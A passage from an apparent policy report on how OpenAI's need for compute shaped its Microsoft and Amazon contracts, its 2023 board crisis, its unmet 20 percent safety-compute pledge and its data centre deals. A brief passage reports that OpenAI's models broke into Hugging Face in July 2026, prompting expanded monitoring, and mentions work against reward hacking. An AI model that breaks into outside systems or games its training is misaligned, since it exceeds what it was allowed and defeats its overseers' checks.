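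Ferguson's objection is a fair criticism of the predictions, but it does not apply to the findings about the contracts. OpenAI's later history only partly supports the warning about lock-in. OpenAI got out of its exclusive arrangement, but it needed Microsoft's agreement and was not completely out until April 2026.

### Microsoft's veto and its share of the profits

The FTC removed names from most of its findings, so they rarely show which company held which right. Court records from Musk's lawsuit supply much of this information for Microsoft. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of these documents, describes a June 2019 OpenAI memo on Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by investment.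 Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of the money, so it could block any of these decisions on its own.

Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but one of its executives testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent as well as that of the two attorneys general. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and later one for every ten people who worked there.

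Microsoft's possible profits were large despite the cap. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told the board that its $13 billion investment would return up to $92 billion. His memo also confirms press reports that this limit would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, calculated that investors and the nonprofit were due $275 billion before any surplus went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had doubted in 2019 that the cap was "terribly constraining", and expected Microsoft to make more from selling OpenAI cloud services than from the investment.

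The prospect of the next investment also gave Microsoft influence. In 2022 people inside OpenAI mentioned $100 million of revenue more than any other goal, according to notes by Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Kevin Scott wanted to see that figure before they would justify investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team. This is good evidence that the need for capital, most of it for compute, changed what the lab worked on, but it does not show that OpenAI dropped any particular safety commitment to reach the target.

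GeekWire reported that supplying OpenAI also left Microsoft's own AI teams short of compute. Nadella testified that the company could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever, one of the four, had written a report accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Brockman resigned that day, and many employees told him and Altman they would leave too.

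On Saturday evening Smith said that Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. That sum would cover their pay and replace their unvested OpenAI equity. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft later extended the offer to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would go.

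According to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023), Nadella said on Monday that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a larger part in OpenAI's governance. Altman returned as chief executive on Tuesday night, with a new board.

Microsoft's compute made its offer believable. People who train frontier models cannot easily start again at a new company, because they need huge numbers of chips and access to the models they were working on. Microsoft had the chips, and its earlier deals with OpenAI had given it rights to the models. In a remark FTC staff later quoted, Nadella said Microsoft could continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared: "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything." GeekWire's account of the documents mentions no threat to cut off OpenAI's supply of chips.

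Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and so gave Altman more leverage. Sutskever said he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI.

But employees had started pledging to leave on Friday, before Microsoft offered them anything, which suggests that loyalty to Altman and Brockman came first. The $25 billion estimate suggests that Microsoft did not expect employees to come for the chips alone, since it was prepared to cover the loss on their stakes in OpenAI, which might collapse. Other companies with plenty of compute would also have hired many of them. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported.

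The revolt would therefore probably have happened without Microsoft, and it might have succeeded. Microsoft let the staff move together and continue the same work at a company that no charity controlled. For directors who cared about the mission, such a move would arguably have been worse than having Altman back. Control of compute helped reverse their decision, but it probably mattered less than the employees' loyalty and equity, without which Microsoft would have had few people to hire.

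Microsoft's influence on the choice of new directors is easier to establish. Altman texted its executives to ask about candidates. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. The economist Larry Summers was appointed even though Microsoft's Smith considered him "too risky". Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think that safety was the problem, according to GeekWire.

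Microsoft, which sold computing power to OpenAI, was thus able to object to possible directors of the OpenAI charity because they had ties to Microsoft's rivals. The board kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but after that week it was clear that most of OpenAI's staff might leave if the board used it.

### What happened to the AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI explained that it needed capital for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. Microsoft's commercial rights would end at AGI, so the most valuable and dangerous technology would stay with an organisation that had a duty to all of humanity. The 36-page contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft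 and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The OpenAI Charter uses nearly the same words. This definition gives no way to decide what counts as most work, or how much better than humans a system has to be.

The two companies reportedly agreed on a different test in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system that could do most jobs but still cost too much to run at a profit would have met the 2019 definition and failed the 2023 one. A profit figure is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, although the companies could still have argued about what a system was able to earn. Under the 2023 test, however, Microsoft's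 rights would end only once OpenAI was able to pay Microsoft in full.

The October 2025 agreement, which accompanied OpenAI's recapitalisation, added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. More importantly, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", according to OpenAI (2025). Luciano-Adams dates Microsoft's access to AGI to the 2023 agreement, but OpenAI listed it as a new term in 2025, and Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial agrees with OpenAI.

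After October 2025, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods. It would no longer have denied Microsoft the AGI itself, which had been the purpose of the clause. In April 2026 the companies removed most of the declaration's remaining effects. OpenAI's payments would now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. The April announcement did not mention the panel or the research rights, which were due to end in 2030 at the latest, so the panel may still decide whether those rights end earlier.

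OpenAI never used the clause, and it probably would not have protected much. It covered who could sell AGI and did not address whether AGI was safe. Microsoft had rights to every model up to the threshold, and a model just short of AGI would be worth almost as much as one just past it. To invoke the clause, OpenAI would also have had to announce that it was cutting off the company that ran its computers and had financed most of its growth. In 2019 or 2023, OpenAI had no other supplier ready to take over.

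The clause did have value in negotiations, since Microsoft would have had little reason to secure rights to models built after AGI if it had thought the clause meaningless. In the same agreement, Microsoft supported the recapitalisation and gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing contracts before other suppliers could. The companies have not said which concessions were exchanged for which. But if OpenAI traded the clause for the freedom to raise capital and buy compute elsewhere, it gave up a commitment to its mission in order to get compute, as the crowding-out hypothesis predicts. By then, the clause was probably weak protection because of the profit test.

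Another explanation is that investors dislike uncertainty and the clause made OpenAI hard to value, as Noles (2026) argued in *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*. A company preparing to sell shares to the public might have wanted to remove the clause for that reason alone. But OpenAI needs investors mainly to pay for compute, so this explanation partly overlaps with the first.

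### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

Microsoft's exclusivity had covered both where OpenAI ran its models and where customers could buy access to them. In January 2025 the companies dropped the requirement that OpenAI use only Azure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), and Microsoft's right of first refusal ended that October. By then OpenAI was also renting capacity from Google. But Azure was still the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the models into their software.

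On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon that strained this remaining exclusivity. Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and adding the rest when certain conditions were met. OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud, and would use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. According to OpenAI (2026), Amazon would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, a platform on which businesses run AI agents. The two companies would build a "stateful runtime environment" to sell to Amazon's customers.

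The word "stateful" mattered because of Microsoft's contract. In a stateless API, each request must include everything the model needs to know. A stateful service keeps a memory of earlier work, so an agent can continue a project for days. In a joint statement on the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said Azure was still the only cloud that could host stateless APIs for OpenAI's models. Amazon could therefore sell the stateful service, but any stateless requests the collaboration sent to OpenAI's models would have to run on Azure, and so would Frontier itself.

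Microsoft executives doubted that this could work. They thought it would break the spirit of their agreement, if not the letter, and considered suing Amazon and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tanna (2026) in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*. A source close to Microsoft said the company would sue over any breach, but it never did.

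By this time OpenAI could buy chips from almost anyone, so its remaining complaint was about reaching customers. In an April memo, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many was Amazon's cloud, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Compute was still part of the cause, because Amazon had put chips, investment and access to its customers into a single deal, and OpenAI needed more customers to pay for the capacity it had ordered.

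The two companies announced new terms on 27 April:

| | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The right to sell all its products through any cloud, the freedom to license its technology to others, and a limit on its total payments to Microsoft | Its share of Microsoft's revenue from reselling its models, and the chance that AGI would end its own payments early |
| Microsoft | An end to its revenue-share payments to OpenAI, and payments from OpenAI until 2030 even if it reaches AGI | Its exclusive licence, its exclusive right to sell the API, and an unlimited share of OpenAI's revenue |

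Microsoft also kept its stake in OpenAI, and its licence lasts until 2032. OpenAI (2026) says its products will still come out first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20 percent of revenue, and The Information reported a limit of $38 billion on the total. If both figures are right, OpenAI will reach the limit after $190 billion of revenue.

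### Whether several suppliers make a lab independent

Resource dependence theory predicts that a lab with more suppliers will have to concede less to each, and the April terms fit the prediction. Two months after OpenAI signed with Amazon, Microsoft gave up rights that it had considered defending in court. Microsoft also had reason to avoid a fight because OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

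But OpenAI made new commitments to get out of the old ones. In October 2025 it promised to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft, and it has promised Amazon $138 billion in all. Amazon also received its own exclusive right over Frontier and customised models for its products. As OpenAI moves work to Amazon's Trainium chips, it will have to write software that it cannot use on Nvidia's, the kind of switching cost that FTC staff described.

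Selling through every cloud also exposes OpenAI to more competition. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, said that Microsoft can now choose among the best models, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best to attract cloud providers". Having several suppliers better protects OpenAI against any one of them, but it is no freer to slow down because it must keep winning customers to pay the larger sums it now owes.

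The new contracts leave in place the conditions that made Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff credible in November 2023. Microsoft still has the chips, a large stake in OpenAI and a licence to its models until 2032. If OpenAI's board dismissed a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, Microsoft could make the staff much the same offer again. Amazon could make one too, though without a comparable licence.

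## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to safety research

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft largely determined how much compute the company could get, but its managers decided which teams used it. In July 2023 they publicly promised 20 percent of the company's compute to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the main team doing that research, and people who knew its work said the team had never received close to the promised amount.

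### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI named the team Superalignment and put Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In 2023 it relied on people judging a model's behaviour, which would stop working once models became much smarter than their judges. Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to find a better method. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, test whether they could trust it, and then scale up its work, which would require "vast amounts of compute".

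OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice. After announcing a new team, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later adds that it will do so "over the next four years" and gives the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI calls the team its main research bet on that problem but expects many other teams to contribute.

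The promise therefore covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and none of what it acquired later. This limit was easy to miss, and Leike himself left it out when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

OpenAI left most of the other terms undefined. It did not say whether "secured" compute included capacity ordered for later or only chips it could already use, which matters a great deal when labs order a year or more ahead. It gave no unit, so the 20 percent could refer to dollars, chips or hours of use. It set no schedule within the four years and named nobody to check its compliance. It also did not publish its total compute, so outsiders could not calculate what 20 percent came to.

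### How little the pledge might require

Because the pledge has no schedule, it can be read as promising either of two amounts of compute that differ by a factor of four. Let S be the compute that OpenAI could use in a year with what it had secured by July 2023, and assume that its total compute triples every year. Safety research could get 20 percent of S every year for four years, or 20 percent of S in total, which averages 5 percent of S a year.

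| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total compute | Safety's share if it gets 20% of S every year | Safety's share if it gets 20% of S spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 3S | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 9S | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 27S | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 40S | 2% | 0.5% |

A reader who took the pledge to mean 20 percent of all OpenAI's compute would expect safety research to receive 8S over the four years. Under the two readings in the table, it would receive 0.8S or 0.2S, a tenth or a fortieth as much.

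The growth rate is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year, and the company's computing power grew faster than that between 2023 and 2025. If the total quadrupled every year instead, safety's share in the fourth year would be 0.3 percent on the first reading and less than 0.1 percent on the second.

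Under either reading, the pledge is most demanding at the start. Setting aside a fifth of all its compute in the first year would have been a real sacrifice for a company short of chips. By the fourth year, the same amount would be less than 1 percent of the compute OpenAI used.

### What the team received

In May 2024, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported that OpenAI had not kept the promise. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never got anything near 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

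OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget that it reviewed every quarter. A team that needed more between reviews could ask for extra GPU time, which staff called "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, managers routinely turned down these requests from Superalignment, even though the team's total compute was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Murati, by then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

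One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or a schedule such as "1% or 2% for the first three years" with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Kahn did not publish a measured figure for what the team received.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But the source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

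Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Leike's reasons for resigning went beyond compute. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, as *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported on the day he resigned. He thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI was long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research.

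Leike's complaint about compute is milder than what the anonymous sources told Fortune, but he made it publicly under his own name. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, but their anonymity makes their accounts harder to check. Still, their accounts agree with his and with one another, and OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them. The team therefore very probably received far less than a fifth of S in its first year, though the exact share is unknown.

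### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

In a letter dated 22 July 2024 (US Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the percentage was. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was keeping its promise, which applied to safety research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Because he answered yes to the first question, he did not have to give a percentage.

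Kwon was right that the 2023 announcement did not reserve all the compute for the Superalignment team. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected many teams to contribute. He was also right about the period. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of the compute at the end.

But in 2023 OpenAI had promised the compute to one problem, the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. It said in the same announcement that the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on misuse, bias and disinformation. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could meet the pledge with work it was already doing in 2023. Kwon's answer therefore widened the promise beyond its original terms. It also does not explain why managers refused compute to the team that OpenAI had called its main bet on the problem.

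The next day, Altman wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon had limited the pledge to resources that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023. Altman made the promise more confusing by leaving out that limit, since his version could mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had. If OpenAI's compute triples every year, a fifth of all of it would be at least ten times as much over the four years as Kwon's version requires.

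### Was a shortage of compute the reason?

A shortage of chips was almost certainly part of the cause, since managers would have had little reason to refuse the team's requests if OpenAI had had chips to spare. But the shortage does not explain why they refused Superalignment in particular, when OpenAI had publicly promised it support.

Office politics may explain some of the team's trouble getting compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source disagreed, saying the team had struggled for compute from the beginning. If so, losing Sutskever made an existing problem worse.

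OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about which research was worth doing. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by describing an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. Leaders who favored this approach might have given Superalignment less compute even when chips were plentiful. However, Altman and Brockman described it only after the team was gone, and OpenAI never withdrew the pledge on those grounds.

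A third possibility is that OpenAI gave less compute to any team whose work did not improve its main product. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), based on interviews with 10 current and former employees, reports that researchers applied to top executives for computing "credits" and that those who did not work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams that built OpenAI's image and video generators, which did not do safety work, also felt neglected. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's compute. The interviews concern 2025 and early 2026, so they are only indirect evidence about Superalignment.

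If this third explanation is right, it supports the crowding-out hypothesis, because each quarter executives would have preferred the work that brought in money for the next chips. The Superalignment team's treatment is better evidence of crowding out than the changes to OpenAI's legal form, because OpenAI made a specific promise of compute and managers refused the team's requests for it. The evidence is still incomplete, because nobody outside OpenAI has shown which projects used the chips the team asked for.

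Scarcity is a weaker excuse for the later years. If OpenAI's compute triples annually, the full amount it promised safety research for the first year would now be less than 1 percent of its annual compute. OpenAI may have provided that much, but it has not published a figure.

### What labs disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has made the most specific disclosure. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Safety's share was about 12 percent for the part of that research that AI systems drive themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how labs allocate compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and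 how well people oversee AI agents.

Anthropic called these estimates conservative and pointed out that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. The estimates also cover only a single week, which Anthropic chose. Tom's Hardware estimates that research, training and internal use together took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If July was similar, 6 percent of research compute was between 4 and 6 percent of the total. That is far below a fifth of current compute, but several times what OpenAI's pledge would require by then under either reading in the table.

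The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not include the amount it spent on safety research. The company did warn investors that such research competes with model development for limited compute, money and staff.

OpenAI has also published a 20 percent figure for safety monitoring, which is separate from its pledge. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded the systems that watch for dangerous behaviour while models train and use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. If a model uses 100 units of compute on monitored tasks, the monitors use about 20 more. This figure doesn't measure safety's share of OpenAI's total compute, most of which may go to uses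 that the monitoring doesn't cover.

In an August interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Altman said OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, but he gave no number. OpenAI also accepted delays that a percentage of compute would not measure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and moved safety and alignment work into its new secure research environments before other work. Those decisions are better evidence of a change in priorities than Altman's remark, although OpenAI made them only after a serious incident.

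### Why safety compute is hard to count

Counting monitoring as safety research can change whether OpenAI meets its pledge. In the example, 20 percent of S would be about 0.7 percent of OpenAI's total compute by July 2026, when the pledge was in its fourth year. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, it would use that much by covering work that took up 3.7 percent of the total. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the version of its pledge that covers all safety work without doing any new research on superintelligence. Monitoring may well prevent more harm this year than basic research would, but it is part of running powerful models, while the Superalignment team was looking for methods that did not exist yet.

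Much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model on human feedback makes it less likely to give harmful answers, and also more useful and easier to sell. OpenAI is working to stop its models from reward hacking, or earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. This work matters for safety, but also for customers, who don't want a coding model that makes unfinished programs look finished.

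Safety work and work on more capable models overlap most in Superalignment's top priority, building an automated alignment researcher. In 2026 Chen described OpenAI's general research plan as leading "towards an automated researcher". A system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, so a lab could count the compute it uses to build one as safety work, as work on more capable models, or as both.

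The compute used to train the models that safety researchers study poses a similar problem. If a lab counts part of a training run as safety compute, the safety share rises without any more experiments being run, but if it counts none, the figure understates the compute that the research depends on.

The size of a 20 percent pledge depends as much on the total it is taken from as on the definition of safety. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only 9.6 percent of that went to the final training runs for models it released, according to Epoch AI. Twenty percent of all research and development compute would be $1 billion, compared with $96 million for the final training runs alone. A lab that used the term loosely could honestly describe either amount as "20 percent of our training compute."

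### What a checkable pledge would specify

To make a promise that others can check, a lab has to choose its definitions in advance and keep them, but it does not have to settle every borderline case.

| Term | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Work that counts | "Superintelligence alignment", which OpenAI later widened to all safety work | A published list of research projects, with monitoring and product safety in separate totals |
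| Total | Compute "secured to date", with no amount | All compute the lab used for research and development in the same quarter |
| Unit | None | Hours of chip use, converted to a standard chip such as the H100 |
| Timing | Four years, with no schedule | A minimum for every quarter |
| Control | None stated | A named research head who can use the allocation without asking for each project |
| Verification | None | An outside assessor who can see the records of chip use and publishes the result |
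| Changes | None stated | Public notice, with reasons, before any reduction |

Such a pledge might promise that in every quarter until the end of 2029, at least 10 percent of research compute will be available to the projects on the list. The 10 percent is only an example, since nobody knows the right amount. The amount reserved would grow with the lab's compute. The quarterly minimum would stop managers from postponing everything to the final year, and if a new executive reinterpreted the promise, the change would show up in the figures.

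The minimum share should be available to safety teams without any requirement to use all of it. A lab that had to use up a fixed share might run pointless experiments at the end of a quarter, or count existing projects as safety work. It would be better to publish how much compute the safety teams could have used, how much they did use, and how many requests for more the managers refused. Regular figures on refusals would have revealed Superalignment's problem months before Leike resigned. A lab might still need to suspend the minimum in an emergency, such as a security failure, but it could report that too.

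Verifying a compute pledge is more practical than it was in 2023. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor measures that include compute allocation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes bringing the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce into the company to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Checking how OpenAI divides its compute would be a modest addition to that work if the company let them see the records.

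An assessor can report that a lab has broken a promise but cannot make the lab keep it. OpenAI made its 2023 pledge in a blog post, and neither the team nor the public could enforce it. OpenAI could make a new pledge to its foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which already has the power to halt a release. If safety research then received less compute than the agreed minimum, the committee could block the next model's release until OpenAI made up the shortfall.

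## OpenAI's data centre programme and its chief executive's duties

Since January 2025 OpenAI has agreed to buy or rent far more compute than it had when it pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety research. In March 2026 Altman stopped directly overseeing the safety and security teams so that he could spend more time raising money and building data centres.

### From Stargate to leased data centres

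Stargate began as a separate company. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company planned to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud provider Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations.

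OpenAI set a target of securing 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. In April 2026 it announced that it had passed the target, having added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days (OpenAI, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). But "securing" capacity mostly means signing contracts for it, and OpenAI was using only about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, is running, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. Many other sites are still under construction.

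By April, OpenAI was using the name Stargate for its whole effort to get compute, and it wrote that financing models "may evolve" as long as the capacity arrived on time. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* describes a move away from the original venture and towards renting compute from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

The largest lease is for a site in Pike County, Ohio, where the US government once processed uranium. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would rent about 8 gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The first 0.8 gigawatts should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI pays for each part only once it is complete.

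The table lists OpenAI's main agreements. The Oracle and CoreWeave amounts are estimates by the brokerage Bernstein, reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The Oracle and Broadcom capacities come from *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* (鲍 and 张).

| Partner | Agreed | What OpenAI gets | Amount | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2025 | Data centre capacity | About $300 billion | 6 gigawatts, mostly unfinished |
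| CoreWeave | 2025 | Cloud rental | Up to $22.4 billion | Not given |
| AMD | October 2025 | Chips, and a warrant for AMD shares | Tens of billions of dollars | 6 gigawatts |
| Broadcom | 2025 | A chip designed for OpenAI | Not given | 1.3 gigawatts planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | Cloud rental | $250 billion | Not given |
| Amazon | 2025, enlarged in February 2026 | Cloud rental | $138 billion | Includes 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips |
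| SB Energy | August 2026 | The Ohio lease | Not given | About 8 gigawatts |
| TensorWave | November 2026 | Six-year rental of AMD chips | Not given | 0.457 gigawatts |

The capacities can't simply be added together, because some agreements cover chips and others cover the buildings that house chips.

### The deals with Nvidia and AMD

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a portion for each gigawatt deployed. OpenAI (2025) expected to settle the details within weeks, but the companies never agreed a deal on those terms. In early 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). In March he ruled out investing that much because OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public, according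 to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nvidia invested $30 billion instead, CTV News reported.

Nvidia then supported OpenAI's purchases in another way. SB Energy has to borrow heavily to build in Ohio, and lenders worry that OpenAI might give up the lease, so Nvidia has guaranteed part of the buildings' value. For example, if OpenAI left a building with a guaranteed value of $12 billion, SB Energy found no new tenant, and the building sold for $8 billion, Nvidia would pay the missing $4 billion. According to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a reading of the companies' regulatory filings, the guarantees cover nine buildings and Nvidia's total liability is capped at $105 billion. The guarantees start only as each building is finished, which Nvidia does not expect before 2028, and Nvidia had paid nothing under them by November 2026.

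The guarantee makes it easier for OpenAI to get compute, but it ties OpenAI to Nvidia because the site will use only Nvidia chips. Nvidia has also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, so it now has money at stake in both the tenant, OpenAI, and the landlord, SB Energy, as well as in its own sales. These terms give Nvidia a strong reason to want OpenAI to keep growing fast enough to pay the rent, but no say over OpenAI's models.

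With AMD the shares go the other way, under a warrant that lets OpenAI earn about a tenth of AMD by deploying 6 gigawatts of its chips. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* describes the TensorWave rental as a further step in that partnership. TensorWave should deliver its first AMD chips to OpenAI in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. The rental's 457 megawatts are less than a tenth of the 6 gigawatts, so OpenAI would have to order much more to earn all the shares. OpenAI has reason to buy from AMD anyway if it wants several suppliers, but the warrant also rewards it for buying more than it otherwise would.

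### What happened to the $1.4 trillion

In late 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, for about 30 gigawatts. In February 2026 the company gave investors a compute spending target of roughly $600 billion through 2030, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). The two figures cover different periods, so the gap between them overstates any cut. If OpenAI spent $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years, it would spend $875 billion in the first five. It would actually spend less than that by 2030, because most of the data centres open late in the period.

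Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported that the projection rose again in July, to $750 billion, after new agreements with cloud providers. A presentation OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal gave $856 billion, though Stan cautions that this figure includes infrastructure and the February one may not. OpenAI's plans through 2030 may therefore be about as large as when Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion.

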